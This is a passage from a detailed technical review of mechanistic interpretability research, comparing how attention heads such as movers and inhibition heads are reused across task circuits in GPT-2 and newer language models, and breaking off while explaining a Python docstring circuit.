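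The world-capitals circuit consists of seven heads and nine MLPs. Early MLPs build up information at the position of "France", and the heads then attend to that position from the end of the prompt and raise the score of "Paris". Merullo and colleagues describe all seven heads as movers when they compute the overlap, and four of them (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) also copy names and colors. Those four are 57% of the movers but only 25% of the circuit's 16 components. Two other familiar movers, 15.14 and 17.4, also contribute, but not enough to be included.

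These heads are not strictly copying, since "Paris" is a different word from "France". The MLPs may have already written something about Paris at the position of "France", so the heads only have to move it. Merullo and colleagues had predicted this from earlier work by Geva, Bastings and colleagues on how models recall facts. Alternatively, the heads' own weights may turn countries into capitals, as Elhelo and Geva found for some heads in other models. Path patching shows that the heads' values depend on early MLPs, above all the first. But the values would depend on the first MLP under either explanation, because it builds much of the model's representation of any word.

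None of these fractions is directly comparable with 25/32 (78%), whose denominator counts the heads that appear in at least one of two circuits. The denominators of 3/18 and 4/16 count the components of a single circuit, including its MLPs. No MLP could have counted toward the 78% overlap, because Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads when they traced the IOI and color circuits. MLPs do matter for IOI, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small can no longer do the task when they disable every MLP after the first.

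Counting only heads, and always dividing by the number in either circuit, puts all the comparisons on the same scale:

| Tasks compared | Published overlap | Shared heads | Heads in either circuit | Jaccard index | Shared heads expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and colors | 25/32 (78%) | 25 | 32 | 78% | 2.1 |
| IOI and greater-than | 3/18 (17%) | 3 | 35 | 9% | 0.7 |
| Colors and greater-than | 4/18 (22%) | 4 | 33 | 12% | 0.7 |
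| IOI and capitals | 4/16 (25%) | 4 | 32 | 13% | 0.5 |
| Colors and capitals | 4/16 (25%) | 4 | 31 | 13% | 0.5 |

On this scale, the gap between the main result and the comparison tasks is wider than in the published fractions, but part of it comes from the sizes of the circuits. Even if all nine greater-than heads were in the IOI circuit, the index would be only 9/29, or 31%. Merullo and colleagues also chose the heads differently, taking a fixed percentage at each stage for the two main tasks but summarizing the components that stood out for the other two. Adding heads 15.14 and 17.4 to the capitals circuit would raise its index with IOI from 13% to 19%.

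The last column shows why random selection is too easy a baseline. Greater-than is meant to be the unrelated task, yet it shares four to six times as many heads with the other circuits as chance would predict. For capitals, the ratio is between seven and eight. Some heads in GPT-2 medium clearly appear in more circuits than others. But an overlap of three or four heads is far below the 25 shared by names and colors, so this general tendency explains only a small part of their similarity, at least judging by two comparison tasks.

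The types of heads that recur are more informative than their number. The greater-than circuit shares mainly induction heads, and its prompts contain a repeated sequence. The capitals circuit shares only movers, and its prompts require the model to fetch something from an earlier position. The color task requires both detecting repetition and fetching information, and it shares both kinds of head. One would expect this pattern if the model had general components for detecting repetition and for moving information, and used each where needed.

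Overlap can also miss similarities in what circuits do. Hanna and colleagues tested this by running one task's circuit on another task and measuring how much of the model's performance it preserved. The circuit for hypernymy, the task of naming the category that something belongs to, performed well on questions about countries and capitals, although the circuits' connections didn't overlap unusually much. But the circuits for countries and capitals did poorly on hypernymy. A Jaccard index can't capture this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

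### A task chosen for its resemblance to IOI

Merullo and colleagues say they chose the color task because they had studied it in earlier work and noticed that it also requires the model to choose an answer from a list that includes distractors. They didn't trace complete circuits for any other tasks while preparing the study. Because the color task was a promising place to look for reuse, the 78% figure can't be used to estimate how much two arbitrary tasks have in common.

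The choice is reasonable for a first test. If the IOI heads hadn't reappeared in a task with such a similar structure, there would have been little reason to look for them elsewhere. The prediction could still have failed, since the prompts differ in vocabulary, grammar and length, and the model might have had separate heads for names and colors. One successful prediction shows that reuse happens but not how common it is, and Merullo and colleagues say they can't confirm the circuit's generality beyond the tasks they studied.

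They also defend the result by saying that preliminary work on greater-than and capitals found "virtually no overlap" with IOI. That is hard to reconcile with their fuller analysis, in which four of the seven heads in the capitals circuit are IOI movers. The remark may predate that analysis. The fuller analysis is less useful as a contrast but more informative about reuse, because it suggests that some movers are used even in tasks that don't resemble IOI.

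A later paper, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), accepts the study as evidence that the two tasks have steps in common, but argues against presuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Some caution is warranted even within the GPT-2 family, because the tasks share fewer of their most important heads in the two larger models.

The overlap also can't show whether the shared heads would respond the same way to the same signal. In the color task, the movers never receive a useful signal from the inhibition heads, so observing the model can't show how they would respond to one. Merullo and colleagues supplied the signal by forcing the inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colors, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%.

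## Changing the heads' attention to test the shared mechanism

Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is stronger evidence of reuse than a list of shared heads. A list doesn't show how the heads affect one another, and it can omit important heads. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching misses some of GPT-2 small's inhibition heads when it keeps only a small share of the connections, because each of these heads has a low score on its own.

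On IOI, the inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. If the same connection works for colors, making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colors should make the mover heads attend less to those colors. This could easily have failed, since the mover heads might respond to the inhibition heads' output only in sentences about names.

### Forcing the heads to attend to the wrong colors

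The inhibition heads normally attend to right and wrong colors alike. Merullo and colleagues overrode the attention of inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 and of the negative mover, 19.1. When the question is about a blue pencil and the other objects are black and yellow, each of these heads puts half its attention on "black" and half on "yellow". The heads' weights stay the same, so each one writes

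½ · W · x_black + ½ · W · x_yellow

where W is the head's own output-value matrix and each x is the residual stream at that color. Later components respond to this output as they normally would.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colors | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | – |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% | 28.5 |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% | 31.9 |
| Both | 93.7% | 44.1 |

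The full intervention caused no new errors, so on 1,000 prompts it corrected 441 of the model's 504 mistakes. The gains from the two interventions applied separately add up to 60.4 points, more than the 50.4 points available, so both must correct at least 100 of the same mistakes.

These accuracies are limited evidence for a shared mechanism because the researchers gave the model the answer. Knowing which two of three colors are wrong is enough to identify the third. The negative mover directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so when it attends to "black" and "yellow", "blue" can get the highest score without any change in the movers. The 78.1% accuracy shows that head 19.1 demotes colors as well as names, but it is not evidence about the connection between inhibition heads and movers. The evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the run with only the inhibition heads and from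 how the movers responded.

Even that run doesn't fully isolate the shared mechanism, because head 12.3 also directly lowers the scores of the words it attends to, in this case the wrong colors. The other two inhibition heads don't do this, and Merullo and colleagues judged the direct effect too small to explain the gain. But they don't report a run without 12.3, or one that forces three unrelated heads from the same layers to attend to the wrong colors. They ran a random-head control for the content gatherers, and a similar one here would have strengthened the result.

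### How the movers responded

Merullo and colleagues compared the movers before and after the full intervention on the 496 prompts that GPT-2 medium originally answered correctly. The movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, with especially large increases for heads 16.15 and 19.15.

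The negative mover can't have caused the changes in the main movers. It is in layer 19, and the main movers are in layer 19 or earlier, so they never receive its output. The inhibition heads are the only forced heads that could have affected them.

A modest shift in attention can triple a mover's contribution if the mover initially attends only slightly more to the right color than to a wrong one. Suppose it puts 0.26 of its attention on the right color and 0.20 on a wrong one, a gap of 0.06. If the reported attention changes are percentage points, the weights become about 0.287 and 0.113, and the gap grows to 0.174. Since a mover raises each color's score roughly in proportion to the attention it puts on that color, its contribution to the logit difference also grows almost threefold. The starting weights are made up, but they show that the reported changes in attention and contribution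 are compatible.

Merullo and colleagues also found that, among all the heads they hadn't forced, those with the largest direct effects on the answer before the intervention tended to increase their contributions most (Spearman rank correlation of 0.69). This suggests that the intervention worked through the existing movers rather than a new set of heads. The correlation is weaker evidence about how the signal reached the movers, because a head that barely affects the answer has little contribution to increase.

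Comparing only prompts the model already got right probably makes the test harder, since the movers had less room to improve. But it also leaves out the 441 prompts on which the intervention changed the answer.

The movers' response is good evidence that the connection between inhibition heads and movers isn't specific to names, but it isn't evidence that the model uses this connection for colors without the intervention. The inhibition heads normally pay little attention to the colors in the new list, so forcing them to put half their attention on each wrong color produces a much stronger signal than the movers would otherwise receive.

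It is also unclear which part of the inhibition signal the movers used, because Merullo and colleagues didn't separate the position signal from the token signal. On IOI, the movers rely mainly on the position signal, which depends on heads that detect the repeated name. The wrong colors usually have no earlier copy for those heads to detect, so the forced heads may have relied more on the token signal, which steers the movers away from the word "black" rather than from a particular position.

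### Why GPT-2 medium doesn't do this by itself

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the content gatherers may not finish supplying information about which object the question is about before the inhibition heads need it to suppress the wrong colors.

The order of the layers makes this plausible. Heads in the same layer all read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so inhibition head 12.3 can receive information from gatherers 11.6 and 11.7 but not from 12.15. Heads 13.4 and 13.13 can receive information from all three, but not from the weaker gatherer, 13.3. The main movers are in layer 14 or later, so they can use the output of all the gatherers.

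Merullo and colleagues speculate that a larger model might avoid the problem by completing the signal earlier or by having more inhibition heads in later layers. They also suggest that a recurrent model, which passes information through the same layers more than once, could use its inhibition heads on a second pass. They don't test these ideas.

Alternatively, the inhibition heads might fail to single out the wrong colors because nothing marks them the way repetition marks the wrong name on IOI. In that case, they would fail even if the information about the question arrived earlier. A task in which repetition marks several wrong answers would show whether the heads can handle more than two candidates without help.

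### The signal between inhibition heads and movers

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) devised such a task after working out what the inhibition heads send to the movers. They returned to GPT-2 small and studied how its four inhibition heads affect the query of mover 9.9.

They started with the composition score, a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how strongly one head's output can affect a later head. If W₁ is the first head's output-value matrix and W₂ is the later head's query-key matrix, the score is

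CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A high score means that the first head writes in directions that the second one reads. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful. Heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues made the pattern clearer by splitting each head into 64 components with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. Each component reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction. One component of inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's components. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component.

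To test whether these components matter, the researchers deleted them from the weights and measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. The average score was about 0.7 before any deletion. Deleting one head's dominant component generally lowered the score by 7–14%, though deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. When they instead kept only the dominant component of each inhibition head, which left four directions out of 256, the score was about 0.3, nearly half the original. When they kept only the direction that each head writes to most strongly, the score was 0.04.

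Merullo and colleagues then replaced a head's whole output with a vector along its dominant direction. In one experiment with head 8.10, pushing the vector one way turned head 9.9's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and pushing it the other way turned it away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. The inserted vector contained nothing from the sentence, so it could only indicate a position, not identify "John" or "Mary".

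Makelov and colleagues had warned that intervening on a single direction can be misleading, because it may change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, *Talking Heads* swaps the signals between paired sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference and reversed the model's choice of name 35% of the time. Makelov and colleagues' baseline scored −8% and 0% on these measures, while an optimized direction scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions found in the weights perform fairly close to the optimized one, but in most sentences they don't reverse the answer on their own.

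Besides the inhibition heads, 8.3 also guides 9.9, and has the strongest connection to it in the weights. Head 8.3 doesn't copy words itself and tends to attend to nouns that fit the current verb. For example, after "I am reading the", it attends to an earlier "book". Its average attention was about 35% for suitable nouns and 5% for unsuitable ones. Strengthening its signal raised 9.9's attention to the same words from 9% to 12%, but the effect varied across examples. This is limited evidence that movers in GPT-2 small, like those in the color task, can also receive a signal about what to copy.

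### Recalling the missing item from a list

The Laundry List task extends IOI to more than two candidates. The first sentence of each prompt lists objects that someone needs to buy. The second gives a shuffled order for buying them but leaves out one object, which the model has to supply. As in IOI, every wrong answer appears twice in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues generated 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

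The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects without any intervention. This is evidence of unaided reuse that the color experiment couldn't provide, though the researchers designed the task to activate these heads. GPT-2 small chose the right object 64% of the time with three objects. It did worse on longer lists and had a strong bias toward the last object.

To test whether the position signal could select among several objects, the researchers varied the dominant components of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Changing one component could direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object. When they changed all three together, over a grid of 9,261 combinations, different regions of this three-dimensional space directed 9.9 to different positions in the list. Each added object took up another region, and with nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented.

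When Merullo and colleagues set the three components to the region for the right answer's position, accuracy rose to 86% on three objects and to about 51% on eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers again had to know the answer to choose the intervention, but they specified only its position, and the mover head retrieved the object. The result supports the idea that a position signal works for both names and household objects. It also fits their view that a crowded signal limits recall from long lists, although other parts of the model could also fail on such lists.

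### Later tests of the signals

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) independently reached a similar result, starting from the heads that receive the signals. Franco and Crovella split a head's query-key matrix into 64 directions and, for each of 256 IOI sentences, kept those that accounted for the head's attention, usually 20 or fewer and often only two or three. Among the earlier heads writing in these directions, 8.6 stood out for both 9.9 and another name mover, 10.0.

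Franco and Crovella then removed or strengthened individual signals. Removing a signal usually lowered the logit difference and strengthening it usually raised it, even though these changes barely altered the residual stream. This confirms that small signals affect the answer and extends the finding beyond head 9.9. But they also found that the relevant directions depend on the input. They point out that *Talking Heads* selected one or two directions by hand and relied mostly on weights, which are the same for every prompt. A connection in the weights may therefore go unused on a particular prompt.

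A shared head may also do different things in different tasks. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) trained masks that keep or suppress individual directions inside heads and MLPs. They found that a small subset of directions could closely reproduce the model's behavior on IOI, and that name movers contain several overlapping functions. Two tasks could use the same mover but depend on different directions within it.

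Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the signals separately for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. Head 9.9 appeared in both groups, but the signals to its query pointed in roughly opposite directions.

When the right name came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 wrote a matching feature at the end of the sentence, which led head 9.9 to attend to that name. When the right name came first, the circuit relied on broader cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues interpret these as different mechanisms. But one would also expect a reversal from the position signal in *Talking Heads*, where opposite directions select opposite names. The two accounts differ mainly in how much of the earlier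 processing they count as part of the mechanism. The descriptions of the signals are also tentative, because a language model wrote them and judged how well they fit.

The name "inhibition head" may be too narrow. With two candidate names, directing a mover head's attention toward one has much the same effect as directing it away from the other. But with three colors or eight household objects, a signal for the right item is no longer equivalent to a signal against one wrong item.

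Franco and colleagues found a similar mix of shared heads and different signals across languages. They translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced the circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The same components recurred, but the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The circuits differed more between less closely related languages, although this comparison covers only six language pairs. Names and colors may likewise reach the same movers in GPT-2 medium through different signals, but none of these later studies traced those signals.

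## Whether overlapping circuits show anything specific

Two circuits can overlap because their tasks use the same mechanism, or because some components matter for almost everything the model does. Merullo and colleagues found that the GPT-2 medium circuits for names and colors share 78% of their heads, but they had only two comparison tasks to help distinguish these explanations. Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five newer models and found that the circuits of unrelated tasks also overlap heavily. However, most of the components those circuits share are MLP blocks, which the circuits for names and colors did not include.

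### Removing another task's circuit

The six tasks are IOI, adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and answering three sets of multiple-choice questions. One set is about the colors of objects in a short passage, and the other two, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, contain science exam questions. The models have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

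For each task, Li and Subramani traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, keeping the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of every component that appears in at least half of these per-example circuits. They did this once with EAP-IG and once with relevance patching.

They first measured consistency, the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The median was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with relevance patching, so a model uses mostly the same components from one example to the next. However, the average for EAP-IG falls to 38.5% if the task's circuit includes only components that appear in every example's circuit.

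They then measured specificity on 200 new examples per task by setting a circuit's outputs to zero and recording the loss of accuracy. For a task A, the specificity gap is

gap(A) = (loss on A without A's own circuit) − (average loss on A without another task's circuit)

If IOI depends on components of its own, removing them should hurt IOI performance more than removing the addition circuit does. The table gives the average gap for each model in percentage points. The last two columns repeat the test with circuits made of individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block.

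| Model | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

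With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit does almost exactly as much damage as removing the task's own. With relevance patching, the average gap is 5.4 points, which comes entirely from the two Gemma models. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for relevance patching.

The components in the EAP-IG circuits matter. Removing them eliminated 56% more of the original accuracy than removing the same number of random components of the same type. For relevance patching, the difference was only 11%, so the small gap there may partly reflect circuits that don't matter much for any task.

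A gap near zero is also hard to interpret when the ablation is very destructive. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for IOI contains about 21 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Ablating that many blocks will probably make the model fail at any task, whichever task the circuit came from. The gap would then be about zero even if the few heads in each circuit were highly specific.

Li and Subramani partly avoid this problem in a further experiment. They split each pair of circuits into shared components and components found in only one circuit, then removed each group separately. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the IOI circuit did little more damage than removing a random set.

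The IOI-only components may still be important. All five models get every IOI example right, and accuracy falls only when another word becomes more likely than the correct name. Other heads may also compensate for the lost components, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, so a measure based on accuracy could completely miss what the IOI-only components contribute.

### How the method changes the overlap

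The circuits EAP-IG finds for two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits the two methods find for the same task. So the choice of method changes a circuit more than the choice of task does.

The circuit found for IOI in Gemma 2 2B depends heavily on the method used. The EAP-IG circuit has about 21 MLP blocks and one head, while the relevance-patching circuit has about four MLP blocks and 17 heads. Judging by the average circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report, the IOI circuit's overlap with the other tasks is about 0.8 with EAP-IG and 0.25 with relevance patching. Depending on the method, researchers using the same model and prompts could conclude that the model treats IOI like every other task or that it mostly doesn't.

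The high figure is also less impressive than it looks. In this model, EAP-IG finds identical circuits for IOI and for the logical expressions, a perfect overlap between two tasks with no obvious steps in common. But when a circuit contains 21 of 26 MLP blocks, there is little room for another circuit to differ. If two tasks each used 21 blocks chosen at random plus one head, they would share about 21 × 21 / 26 ≈ 17 components, for a Jaccard index of

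17 / (22 + 22 − 17) ≈ 0.63

The usual calculation treats all 234 components as equally likely and would put the chance level at about 0.05. A single overlap figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows the method, the circuit sizes and the mix of heads and MLP blocks.

Overlap is somewhat informative when these are held constant. The two sets of science questions have the most similar circuits, with an index between 0.76 and 0.96. With relevance patching, the circuit for the color questions also overlaps strongly with the circuits for the science questions (0.46–0.86). The subjects differ, but both kinds of question ask the model to choose a lettered answer, so the overlap may reflect the prompt format.

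This criticism applies less to the 78% overlap between the names and colors circuits than to most such figures, because the same method, path patching, produced both circuits and the much lower overlaps with the comparison tasks. Another method could still give a different number.

### Circuits with and without MLP blocks

Li and Subramani scored heads and whole MLP blocks together, whereas the 78% overlap for names and colors is for heads alone. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads but only 28 MLP blocks, one per layer, and every block processes every position in the text. MLP blocks are 4% of these components but about 35% of the model's IOI circuit.

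Such large components are likely to recur in any circuit. For example, the first block in GPT-2 small helps build word representations that nearly every task needs. A block also contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using different parts of it.

The reported averages allow a rough estimate of how much the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-3B overlaps with the others in heads alone:

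1. The IOI circuit has about 39 heads and 21 MLP blocks, and the other circuits have about 38 heads and 20 blocks on average.
2. IOI shares 28 components with another task on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.31.
3. At least 14 of the shared components are MLP blocks, because 14 blocks appear in all six circuits. On average, no more than about 18 can be, because some of the other circuits have fewer blocks than the IOI circuit.
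4. That leaves between 10 and 14 shared heads, out of 63 to 67 in either circuit, for an index between 0.15 and 0.22.

The actual number of shared heads is roughly five or six times the two or so expected by chance, similar to the ratio for names and greater-than in GPT-2 medium. But the index is far below the 78% for names and colors. The comparison is only approximate because path patching selects heads in stages, while EAP-IG ranks all components at once.

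Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific, as the table shows, but their median consistency is only about 4%, so they hardly describe a task in general. IOI is an exception to this specificity, because removing its neuron circuit doesn't lower its accuracy at all. That would make sense if the heads, which these circuits exclude, mostly determine which name the model outputs.

Li and Subramani found a related pattern in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into a large set of more interpretable features. Removing the 256 features common to most IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. A general mover head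 would be consistent with this, since the same head would carry different information each time, but the experiment didn't test heads.

### The three heads shared by all six tasks

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks, and the other three are attention heads 4.10, 9.21 and 15.18. Li and Subramani examined where these heads attend from the last position, using 16 prompts per task.

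Head 4.10 appears in every circuit, but it is an attention sink, a head that attends mostly to the start of the text, where there is usually nothing relevant to the task. It gives 76% of its attention to the first token and about 10% to the body of the prompt. A head shared across circuits therefore does not necessarily perform a shared step in solving the tasks.

Head 9.21 puts 42% of its attention on the opening token and 39% on the body of the prompt. On the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.

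Head 15.18 looks most like a mover. It puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads do. It puts 47% of its attention on the names in IOI, 47% on words such as "true" and "false" in the logical expressions, and 34% on the digits in addition.

Li and Subramani measured only attention, so it is unknown whether head 9.21 or 15.18 copies anything. They didn't compute a copy score or compare the heads' attention with their output. Attention to names isn't enough to show copying, because inhibition heads attend to names too. The 47% figure also combines attention to all the names in a sentence, so it doesn't show whether 15.18 prefers the correct one.

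Simple copying also probably doesn't explain the head's role in addition, because the sum usually can't be copied from the digits of the two numbers. Head 15.18 may instead bring information about the relevant words to the last position for later layers to process. That would make it a general-purpose head, but more like a content gatherer than a mover.

Results from the instruction-tuned version of the same model also suggest that attending to relevant text and copying it often depend on different heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compares the 20 strongest "contextual heads", which influence how much the model attends to relevant passages, with the 20 strongest "retrieval heads", which copy words from the input to the output. Only five heads are on both lists.

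### Heads that copy irrelevant words

Another kind of study searches for heads directly by testing how a model behaves without them. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a language model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Researchers call this tendency to repeat earlier words, even irrelevant ones, contextual entrainment. In 2025, Niu and colleagues traced it to heads that seemed largely specific to one relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals.

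In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this on 19 relations in Llama-3.1 8B, including the colors of objects, their parts and the tools used for a task. They gave every head a switch and used gradient descent to find the 80 heads whose removal most increased the right answer's lead over the distracting word. They ran the search once for each relation and once on a mixture of all 19.

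Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the 19 searches for a single relation. About 63 would have done so if each search had picked 80 of the model's 1,024 heads at random. The average overlap is better evidence of a shared core. On average, a search for one relation shared about 33 heads with the mixed search, compared with 6 expected by chance.

Zheng and Shi also tested whether heads found for one relation affect others. Removing them increased the right answer's lead by 4.72 logits on new examples of the same relation, by 3.16 on related relations and by 2.80 on unrelated ones. Removing 80 random heads reduced the lead slightly. Much of the effect therefore carries over to unrelated relations, but some is specific to the original one. Unlike the EAP-IG circuits, these sets of heads contain no MLP blocks, and they have a clearly larger effect on the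 task used to find them.

The model does not need the shared heads for everything. Zheng and Shi removed the 80 heads found in the mixed search and gave the model ordinary questions without a distracting sentence. The right answer was among its top three predictions 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% before. Removing heads found for a single relation lowered the figure to 78.5% on average. But on a small set of prompts that required using the context, the share with the right answer in the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%, as one might expect if some of the heads also do useful copying.

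Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Still, all 19 relations use the same format, a true statement followed by a parallel question, so they differ less from each other than IOI and addition do. Zheng and Shi also didn't test whether each head copies the words it attends to, so some of the 80 heads might guide other heads instead of copying.

### Heads that help with translation

Translation offers a wider range of tasks. English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied such ambiguities in four models and four target languages. They forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the noun, and measured how often the model then preferred the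 right translation. Trying every head would take too long, so for most of the tests they used gradients to select the most promising 3% of combinations.

Maka and colleagues call some heads general-purpose because they improved results for several kinds of ambiguity, in several languages, and when attending to different words. The gains are modest. In one experiment on EuroLLM 1.7B, a small European model, forcing such a head to attend to the relevant noun in the earlier translation raised accuracy on German pronouns from 83.1% to 86.1%. As in the color experiment on GPT-2 medium, the intervention shows what the head can do with the right attention but doesn't show what it normally does.

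Some heads already attended strongly to the relevant word, but increasing or decreasing that attention made no significant difference. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads perform the same function. The measured overlap between tasks also depended on whether they counted heads by where they attended or by their effect on the translation. For pronouns and other cases of grammatical gender, the languages shared many heads that attended to the right words, but far fewer whose attention improved the translation.

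Maka and colleagues also tried the method on IOI with EuroLLM 1.7B, which started with a logit difference of 5.26. The largest gain, more than 57%, came from forcing a head to attend from the last position to the first mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. A name mover would copy that name and reduce the difference. The result better fits an inhibition head or a negative mover like 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, though they didn't test for either role. The heads they single out on IOI also differ from the ones they single out as general-purpose in translation.

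### A flaw in the method or shared machinery?

Li and Subramani consider two explanations for the overlap they found. Circuits of this kind could be flawed because their components are too large to separate one task from another. Or models might learn general operations during training, such as retrieving a word from the text, and apply them wherever they help. In that case, one would expect different tasks to share components.

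The first explanation is more convincing for MLP blocks, because neurons are far more task-specific than whole blocks, which suggests that different tasks often need different parts of the same block. An overlap made up mainly of MLP blocks is therefore poor evidence of a shared algorithm.

The evidence for shared machinery is better for attention heads, especially when researchers select heads by what they do. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that between 41.5% and 57.6% of the retrieval heads in three models serve all five languages tested, which include Chinese and Swahili. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) finds that similar tasks use some of the same heads in Vicuna-33B, an older and larger model, but the heads that retrieve the answer vary with the relation between the words. The paper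 interprets the sharing as an efficient use of the model's parameters, though it compares tasks designed to resemble one another.

If a head is a general mover, removing it should worsen performance on tasks that require copying a word from the prompt and mostly spare tasks that don't. If every task needs the head, performance should drop on both kinds. Zheng and Shi's experiment comes closest to this test, because removing the shared heads reduced unwanted copying but left ordinary factual answers almost unchanged. In GPT-2 medium, the test would compare the effect of removing head 15.14 or 16.15 on the names and colors tasks with the effect on the greater-than task, where copying doesn't give the answer.

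## Argument movers in code docstrings and letter movers in acronyms

Merullo and colleagues chose the color task because it resembled IOI. Two other studies found mover heads in tasks chosen for different reasons. In one task, a much smaller model completes the documentation of a Python function. In the other, GPT-2 small forms acronyms. Wang and colleagues found the name movers in GPT-2 small, so the acronym study's list of heads can be checked directly against the IOI circuit.

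### The docstring task

A docstring is text at the top of a Python function that explains what the function does. In one common style, each argument (named input) gets its own line, which starts with ":param" and the argument's name. The lines follow the order of the arguments in the function's definition, so the next name is predictable.

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied how a toy model released by Neel Nanda makes this prediction. The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and was trained on ordinary text and Python code. They found the task by looking for code on which this model did much better than a similar three-layer model.

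In their first prompts, the function had four arguments, such as "load", "size", "files" and "last". After docstring lines for "load" and "size", the model correctly predicted "files" about 75% of the time. At least three methods give this answer:

- **Matching:** find "size", the last argument documented, in the definition and predict the argument after it.
- **Counting:** predict the third argument on the third line.
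- **Exclusion:** rule out the names that have already appeared twice and choose the earlier of the two that remain.

Exclusion is close to what GPT-2 small does on IOI. Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly sure that the model uses both matching and counting to some degree. To study matching alone, they added arguments to the definition so that the other two methods would give wrong answers. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example, shown here without the descriptions:

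```
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """...
    :param state: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The right answer is "shape", which follows "size" in the definition. Counting the arguments after "self", a standard first argument in Python, gives "state". Excluding the names already documented leaves "files", "obj", "shape" and "option", and a preference for earlier names would favor "files".

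Accuracy on these prompts fell from 75% to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing among six arguments. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives a figure between 60% and 65% for the same model. The average logit difference between the right argument and the highest-scoring wrong one was 0.5, which makes the right one about 1.6 times as likely. The fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much the model relied on counting or exclusion, because the new prompts also have more candidates and look less natural.

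### How the model finds "shape"

Heimersheim and Janiak patched in activations from three kinds of altered prompt. One replaced the answer in the definition, one replaced the two arguments before it, and one replaced the names in the docstring. Each let them follow a different piece of information through the layers. In the example, the circuit works as follows:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" to "size" itself and writes information about that name at the comma.
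2. Head 2.0 attends from "shape" to the comma and brings the information to "shape". That position now holds a record that "size" came before it.
3. In the docstring, head 0.2 marks "size" as the word after ":param". At the final ":param", head 1.4 uses this mark to attend to "size" and brings its identity to the end of the prompt. This is an induction step.
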